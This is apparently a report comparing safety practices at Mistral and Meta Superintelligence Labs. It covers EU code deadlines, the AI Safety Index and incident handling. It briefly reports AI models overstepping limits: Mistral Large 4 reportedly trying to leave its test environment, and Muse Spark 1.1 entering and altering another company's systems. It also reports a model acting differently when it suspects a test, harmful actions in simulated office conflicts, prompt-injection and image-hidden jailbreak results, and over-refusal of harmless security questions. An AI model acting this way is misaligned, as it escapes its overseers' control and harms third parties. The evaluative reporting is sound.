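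The reply explains only part of the low grades. English translations of earlier versions of the rules already existed, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's ratings to Chinese regulation, which they declined to treat as leadership by the companies. In their view, leaving the risks of highly advanced AI entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

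That last judgement is somewhat harsh on Z.ai, which according to the institute had at least some safety research built into its products. A company that obeys a demanding law has real capacity, whatever its motives. But better translation would not change CAISI's results, because the language of a developer's filings does not affect whether jailbreaks work on its model. If DeepSeek and Z.ai have also tested for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they could answer much of the criticism by publishing the results in Chinese.

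## Mistral and the deadlines of the European Union's code

The French company Mistral publishes open weights, as DeepSeek and Z.ai do. For its first two years, no French or EU law required it to assess a model's risks before release. That changed in August 2025, when the EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models. Mistral has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for meeting the act's duties for the most powerful models.

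### From Mistral 7B to Large 4

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. On 27 September the company released Mistral 7B for anyone to download, acknowledging that the chat version had no moderation mechanism.

Mistral added safety tools slowly, and mostly as products for its customers. The dates below come largely from Mistral AI's *Changelog*.

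| Step | Date | Time since the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, a public chatbot | 26 February 2024 | 5 months |
| Moderation service for customers | 6 November 2024 | 13 months |
| Guardrails that customers can set for their agents | 12 March 2026 | 29 months |
| Shieldstral, a downloadable safety classifier | 4 August 2026 | 34 months |
| Large 4's weights, after a trial with outsiders | 29 October 2026 | 37 months |

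Shieldstral is a small model that checks text and images against rules a customer writes in plain language, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). It suits a company that expects its customers to do much of the content review. Customers who don't want a filter can leave it out.

Mistral's documentation was still thin when it released Large 3 in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found that the model card mainly explained how to run the model. However, the index's entry links to another company's model, so it may be mistaken.

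Mistral launched Large 4 more cautiously. It opened a paid preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights three weeks later. In the meantime, security specialists and public authorities could test a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral also promised to describe its safety tests. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned.

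Mistral kept training the model during the preview, and Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* reports that this further improved its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The outside testers may therefore have spent much of the three weeks on a less capable model than the one Mistral published. It would have been better to finish training, test the final version and then release it.

Punto Informatico also reports that the final model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests, but does not explain who measured this or which requests they used. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that the preview solved 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. CAISI had found the same pattern in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The two figures could both be right, because a hacking exercise need not sound malicious, but an attacker can also phrase a request as an exercise.

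Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its test environment and that the company had prevented it. If so, Mistral's containment worked where OpenAI's and Anthropic's had failed. His remark, as reported, includes no date or description that an outsider could check. Stock also told reporters that once the model is out "it's impossible to contain access" (CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*).

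### Outside tests of Mistral's models

In the harshest published test, from May 2025, the American AI security company Enkrypt AI gave 500 sensitive prompts to Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that read images as well as text. Digitaltoo's *Mistral AI enfrenta graves riesgos éticos en sus modelos de IA* (2025) reports that the models were up to 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material on the sexual exploitation of children, and 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the weapons tests, Enkrypt hid instructions inside image files, which ordinary text filters can miss.

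The ratios are less precise than they sound. No model can fail more than 100 per cent of the time, so if Mistral's failed 60 times as often as a rival, the rival failed on fewer than 2 per cent of prompts. With 500 prompts divided among several subjects, that could mean one or two failures, and one more would have changed the ratio a lot. Enkrypt also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Even so, both models gave advice on grooming a minor, with a note that it was illegal or for educational use, which is unacceptable whatever the ratios are.

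Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on child safety, worked with Thorn, an organisation that fights child exploitation, and would study the report. By then Pixtral 12B had been public for eight months and Pixtral Large for nearly six.

Newer models may be better. In one informal test, Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77 per cent of 30 harmful requests, and the tester thought Mistral's recent releases had improved. With so few requests, the true rate could easily be 60 or 90 per cent.

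Most independent results for Large 4 measure its capabilities. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave the preview 82 per cent on a test of end-to-end security work. That put it ahead of the Chinese open models in the comparison published in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It scored only 16 per cent on another security test. These scores don't measure safety, but a model this good at finding vulnerabilities needs more testing before its developer gives up control of it.

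### Whether the AI Safety Index is unfair to open weights

In July 2026 Mistral came last of nine companies in the AI Safety Index, with an F in every domain except information sharing, where it received a D-. The reviewers criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and its leaders' habit of playing down the risks of advanced AI. Mensch has since dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving.

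Mistral told the news agency AFP that the assessment was designed for closed models and "penalises" open ones. It argued that companies using open weights decide how to adjust and deploy them and can build the controls their situation requires (Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*).

The objection is partly right. One of the 37 indicators measures how well a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, and stopping them is close to impossible once the weights are public. Benchmarks of a bare model also don't account for the filters a careful customer adds. These indicators belong to current harms, one of six domains. If the panel had raised Mistral's grade there from F to C-, the grade of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, its domain score would have risen by at most 1.7 points and its overall score by at most 0.28, from 0.33 to 0.61.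 At 0.61, Mistral would have passed DeepSeek but not xAI, and its overall grade would still have been an F.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish open weights, and all three scored higher. Mistral lost most of its marks in areas that have little to do with how a company distributes its models, since any developer can write a safety framework, protect whistleblowers or answer a survey. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many times" without getting its questionnaire back. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* also gives the company no points for explaining how it acquires training data, and quotes its policy of not commenting on the subject.

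Open weights also weaken Mistral's case in one respect. Customers can add a filter, but few can test whether a trillion-parameter model would help someone build a weapon, so the developer still has to do that testing.

### Framework, safety staff and incident channel

Mistral had no published safety framework on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. No post title on Mistral's blog from then until 24 August announces one. The company may have an unpublished one, because the code requires signatories to give their framework to the EU's AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity outlet, mentions an online "AI Governance Hub" where Mistral keeps material on risk.

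Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so there is no company-reported number of safety staff to compare with xAI's four or Z.ai's ten. Stock, who spoke for the company about Large 4's behaviour in testing, leads its science work rather than a safety team.

There is better evidence that outsiders can report a security flaw and get it fixed. In September 2024 Mistral added a defence to Le Chat after researchers Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes showed how a disguised prompt could extract users' personal data. In August 2025 it changed how its service sends answers because Microsoft researchers had found that an eavesdropper could learn something from the length of each piece of an answer. The changelog does not give the dates of the reports, so how quickly Mistral responded is unknown.

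Mistral's channels for other incidents are specialised. The company has promised to let users report child abuse material, and its *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers who hold confidential weights to report any leak immediately to an address in its legal department.

### Which models the code covers

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect society at large. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. Open weights do not exempt a model from these duties. They may even count against it, since the act treats how a company releases a model and how easily users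 can remove its safeguards as influences on the risk (Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*).

Large 4 is probably above the threshold. Clubic reports that Mistral trained it for two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the maximum over 60 days is

4,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

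No training run reaches the chips' maximum speed, but Large 4 would have passed 10²⁵ operations at only a fifth of that speed, and developers commonly achieve a third or more. The estimate is rough because the speed depends on the exact chip and the numerical precision used.

The European Commission lists Mistral among the code's signatories. Signing is optional, and a company may show in some other way that it complies with the act. Mistral told AFP that it complies, without specifying which duties it meant.

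Under the code, small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may qualify for simpler ways to comply and for exemption from some reporting, and they can ask the AI Office for help. By the EU's usual definition, the upper limit is 749 employees and either €150 million in annual turnover or €129 million in assets. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*. Its assets are therefore almost certainly over the limit, so to qualify it would need to have no more than 749 employees and €150 million in turnover.

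### When the documents are due

The last column below applies the deadlines to Large 4, assuming that the code covers the model and that the paid preview counted as its release.

| Duty | Deadline | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | two weeks after learning that it will meet the threshold | probably before or during training |
| Approve a safety framework | four weeks after that notice, and at least two weeks before release | by 22 September 2026 |
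| Give the framework to the AI Office | five business days after approval | by 29 September |
| Submit a model report with test results and the reasons for release | by release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | 6 October, or 27 October |
| Review the framework | at least once a year | by October 2027 |
| Update the report on the most capable model | every six months in most cases | by April 2027 |

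The framework must explain what level of risk the company accepts, and the company must use that level to decide whether to proceed. Setting the criteria first suits a new developer reasonably well, because it must settle them at least two weeks before release, when the results may still be incomplete. But the company writes the criteria itself, as xAI did, and two weeks is too short to build a missing capability. A company that starts hiring testers when it notifies the Commission will probably miss the deadline or submit a weak report.

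The extra 15 business days are more questionable for open-weight models. If Mistral had used all of them, its full report would have been due on 27 October, the day it planned to publish the weights, and the AI Office would have had no time to read the report before the release.

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can now request information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), so both Pixtral models have until then if the rules cover them at all. CNA's report on Large 4's release mentions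 no action by the Commission, but the Commission can ask a company for documents without announcing it, so it may still have acted. Large 4 would be an awkward early test of its recall power because the model's weights are already public.

### A serious incident on a Friday evening

The code sorts serious incidents into four classes. The deadlines run from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The dates are for a company that reaches that point on Friday 8 January 2027.

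| Incident | First report | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Sunday 10 January |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | Wednesday 13 January |
| A person's death | 10 days | Monday 18 January |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Saturday 23 January |

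These classes include much smaller events than California's law does. But the deadline starts only when a company notices an incident, so it never starts for a company that never looks. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first breaches in 2026, and under a rule like this the five days would have begun only in July. To limit this problem, the code requires companies to monitor their models after release. For open-weight models, that largely means following the news and research and making it easy for others to report incidents.

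Suppose a customer calls at 7 p.m. that Friday. An agent built on the company's model has destroyed a water utility's control records, and engineers there think the damage is permanent. The company has about 500 employees, hosts the model itself and has also published the weights.

| By | Task | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8 p.m. | record the time of the call, judge how serious it is, start the emergency plan | incident commander |
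| Friday, midnight | restrict the agent's tools or restore an earlier model, and save the logs | engineer |
| Saturday evening | reproduce the failure, look for other victims, warn customers and known hosts of the weights | researcher and engineer |
| Sunday, noon | draft a report on the harm, the sequence of events, the model and the response so far | commander |
| Sunday, 7 p.m. | check the report and send it to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate | commander |
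| Sunday 7 February | send an update if the incident is unresolved, and another at least every four weeks | commander |
| Tuesday 16 March | send the final report, if the company resolved the incident on 15 January | commander and researcher |

The EU's general rules on legal deadlines require any period of two days or more to include two working days, which would move the first deadline from Sunday to Tuesday. It is unclear whether those rules apply to a voluntary code, so a careful company would plan for Sunday.

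The weekend's work needs at least three people if it takes 60 hours in total (12 for the first response, 30 for the investigation and 18 for the report) and nobody can work more than 24 of the 48 hours. Three people could work up to 72 hours between them, but two could work only 48. The three roles also require different skills, and a company that wants a lawyer to read the report needs a fourth person.

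Mistral needs nine people to have three available every weekend if nobody is on call more than one weekend in three. That is fewer than 2 per cent of its employees, and they can have other jobs during the week. Mistral has enough money to afford this.

The customer in the example also reached someone by telephone. If it had emailed a legal department instead, as Mistral's terms require for leaked weights, the message might have gone unread until Monday morning, after the cautious Sunday deadline.

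## Meta Superintelligence Labs: a new laboratory inside an old company

Meta Superintelligence Labs, formed in June 2025, is a new unit of Meta and could use its parent's weekend responders, whereas Mistral has to find its own. Meta has run social networks for two decades, so the laboratory started with content reviewers, security engineers, lawyers and a bug bounty programme that dated from 2011. If inheriting such people saves a developer much time, the saving should be visible here.

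### Hiring, cuts and the safety teams

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests models. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's Chief AI Officer and the laboratory's leader. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of SSI, joined Meta the same summer.

In October 2025, Axios reported that Meta was cutting about 600 of the laboratory's jobs. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left around the end of the year. Meta was also reducing some of the safety capacity that the laboratory had inherited from the company. NPR had reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of products for privacy and social risks, and in October Meta laid off some of the reviewers.

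Even so, the laboratory had far more safety staff available than an independent newcomer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which describes how it tested the laboratory's first model, credits 16 core contributors, 50 other contributors and 42 people who worked on safeguards, as well as a policy team. xAI reported four technical safety staff when it was more than two years old. The comparison overstates Meta's advantage, because some of the people Meta credits may have contributed a single test, whereas xAI counted only those who worked mainly on safety.

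The lab also inherited some of its tools for alignment work from Meta. The testers reused CyberSecEval, a set of security tests that Meta first published in 2023, and adapted an automated attacker called GOAT from earlier research at the company. GOAT's lead author, Maya Pavlova, is among the contributors.

### A framework on the day of release

The laboratory inherited a safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, which Meta had written to fulfil commitments it signed in May 2024. The laboratory published a revised version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark. Anthropic took about two and a half years from its founding to publish a framework, and xAI took 29 months to finish one. By this measure, Meta's laboratory saved roughly two years. An independent company founded in 2025 would have saved some of that time anyway, since it could have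 copied the structure of its competitors' published frameworks.

The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta rates a model "high" risk if its release could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios. Meta may then release the model only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The rating is a judgement, with no numerical limit that an outsider could check.

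Two people make most of the decisions. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments, and the Chief AI Officer, who also leads the laboratory that built the model, must approve releases. Meta also requires a company-wide risk review before any launch, and its board provides oversight. These could be useful checks on an executive who wants to release his own product, and a start-up would have to create them from scratch. But the framework doesn't show how often the company-wide reviewers have delayed an AI model, or whether automation has weakened their work.

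### What Meta tested before releasing Muse Spark

Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratory spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems from the ground up before Muse Spark's release. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year and, unlike the earlier Llama models, did not have open weights. Meta could therefore withdraw the model, which it at first offered only through its Meta AI assistant.

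| Area | Some of the results | Meta's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | without safety training, the model gave possibly or likely enabling help on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones | high before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
| Cyberattacks | solved 19 of 27 challenges that each tested one skill, and none of 10 complete attacks | moderate or lower |
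| Loss of control | did poorly at pursuing a hidden goal, but took harmful actions in 48 per cent of simulated office conflicts | moderate or lower |
| Ordinary content | met Meta's own limits in every category; no figures published | outside the framework |

The weapons result led Meta to add safeguards, including refusals and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. With these safeguards, Meta AI refused 98 per cent of harmful requests in a set of 501 about biology, compared with 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75 per cent for GPT-5.4. Meta tested the other two models through their business interfaces, without the extra filters in their consumer apps, so Meta AI's lead may be smaller than it looks.

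The safeguards also increased refusals of harmless questions about computer security, from 11 per cent for the model alone to 30 per cent for Meta AI in its fast mode.

At least six outside organisations took part. Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking tests. Charlemagne Labs analysed how scammers could use AI and built a test of how well a model can deceive a victim in conversation. Gray Swan found Muse Spark easier to hijack with hidden instructions than the other models it evaluated. Scale AI measured how readily the model helped with serious harm, but Meta owns nearly half of Scale, so its check was hardly independent. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes another test, which researchers led by the university designed and Meta ran.

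HandshakeAI supplied testers who tried by hand to get the model to break its rules. They spent about 149 hours, less than four weeks of work for one person. Nine of their 58 attempts against Meta AI succeeded. After Meta changed the system, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and only two still produced forbidden content. This is good evidence that outside testing improved the product before release and didn't have to take long.

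Scale's test showed that fitting a model into an existing product can make it riskier. Meta AI's risk score was 24, worse than the 20 for the model alone. Meta found that the product's instructions could change the model's behaviour and partly cancel the benefit of its safeguards. By adjusting those instructions, Meta reduced the success rate of the hardest conversational attacks from 63 to 52 per cent, which is still high.

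Apollo Research tested Muse Spark's alignment and found that it recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves. In one of Meta's checks, the model correctly declined to guess 82 per cent of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57 per cent when it did not. It voiced suspicion in only 100 of 1,178 cases, so the overall score rose by about two points. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and Meta acknowledges that its measure is incomplete.

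Meta dated the safety report 28 April, 20 days after the release, although Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) had summarised the results on release day. The 28 April date would just have met the extended deadline in the EU's code, which Meta has refused to sign. Before the full release, Meta had switched on the weapons safeguards and tried early versions on a small share of users. xAI could have released its prompt edits in stages like this.

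The ordinary content tests are the most disappointing part. Meta has reviewed posts about self-harm, violence and child safety for many years, and that experience should have helped most here. It tested Meta AI against dozens of such categories in several languages but published no violation rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experience helped.

### From sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index

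Meta rose from sixth in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026, largely because its competitors' scores fell. Even its December score would have put it fourth in July. But Meta did make some real improvement, since its score rose by at least 0.15 points while the scores of all four companies that had been close to it in December fell.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a framework that describes risks and threats in more detail, and with a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. Both extended what Meta already had. Widening a bug bounty is much quicker than starting one, because the company already has people to check reports and pay for them.

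The reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and an audit of the framework. They also counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Meta received a D- for current harms, the domain closest to content review.

The institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The agreement is most likely the one with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical memoir. In 2025, Meta took legal steps to stop her from promoting it. A large legal department helps when a state demands an incident report within days, but it can also make employees more afraid to warn anyone.

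The new framework promises confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. However, every report ultimately goes to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, as well as to an internal governance team, so those two executives would receive any employee's complaint that they had released a model too early.

### Rules for minors that the inherited staff had approved

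In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

These rules predated the new laboratory, so it can't be blamed for writing them. But the staff it inherited did not help in this case. Experienced reviewers had approved a plainly unacceptable rule, and a reporter found it. A new company with no lawyers might have made the same mistake, but it would not have inherited a rule that several departments had already approved.

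By April 2026, Meta had a separate set of stricter rules for users under 18 and tested Meta AI against them before launch. It published no results for these tests either.

### A breach during a partner's test

In early August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a security test. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had also changed those systems, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta blamed Irregular, which had set up the test environment incorrectly. NPR (2026) reported that Irregular had also set up the faulty environments in Anthropic's case.

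Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, not from its own staff, according to am730's *Meta AI模型測試期間「越獄」入侵其他公司系統 近期第三宗事故*. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* adds Meta's claim that it was notified immediately after the incident, which is hard to check without the date of the breach. Meta's security engineers may be excellent at monitoring the company's own networks, but this test ran in a partner's environment. Anthropic, which has far fewer people, had the same gap in monitoring.

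Even with the lawyers and press officers the lab inherited from Meta, the response was not especially open. Meta confirmed the breach after The Information had reported it, and promised to explain it fully after investigating. NPR could not get more detail about what the model had done. On 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped account of how it detected and contained the incident. Anthropic, by contrast, had published its own account a week after it began searching.

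Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) rated the model "high" risk before safeguards, apparently in cybersecurity as well as weapons. The safety and security teams that had signed in April also signed this report. They had recognised that the model was becoming more dangerous, but this did not ensure that its next test was properly sealed.

### Faults in the Muse agent

Meta launched an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and it soon topped the American iPhone download chart, according to Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*. In the April tests, Muse Spark had been weakest as an agent. Instructions hidden in material it was reading had hijacked it in 12 per cent of cases, against 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark had also disclosed most personal details in at least one inappropriate setting. Meta had described these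 results as a baseline for future products, because Meta AI did not yet have broad access to users' other services.

Meta faced a security vulnerability within three weeks of the launch. It initially classed the flaw as SEV-2, the third-highest level on its severity scale, and strengthened its warning to users, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Having a severity scale already in place helps because staff don't have to debate what counts as "serious" during an emergency. However, a warning still leaves users to protect themselves.

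Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees complained about Muse on internal forums in November, fearing it was mixing up different people's accounts. Lebanon24's *رسائل وأرصدة مصرفية لا تخص أصحابها.. خلل يلاحق ميوز التابع لـميتا* describes one employee who received bank balances in a conversation about the weather and tides, and another who got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she did not recall letting Muse read. It also quotes Meta's reply that staff test different versions from the public one. Meta called the cases isolated, according to Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026).

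The inheritance probably did help here, because Meta has tens of thousands of employees who can try a product and complain to the colleagues who built it, whereas SSI has little more than 50. It is less clear whether Meta fixed the faults before they reached any users of the public app. A mix-up between accounts would also be an ordinary software fault, and tests of the model alone could easily miss it.

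Meta has contained at least one internal failure quickly by the standards of the other incidents. An AI agent gave an engineer's colleague bad technical advice, and staff gained access to company and user data they should not have seen. The exposure lasted almost two hours, Bonifield reported for The Verge, and Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The fault was on systems that Meta's own engineers ran.

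### The delayed Muse model

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He said this while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. His remark does not establish whether the laboratory's testers, the parent company's security staff or an outsider found the problem.

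Meta's money may have helped the new lab more than Meta's staff did. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it can postpone a model without endangering the company. A start-up that depends on its next release would have a much harder time postponing it, even if its testers had found the same fault.
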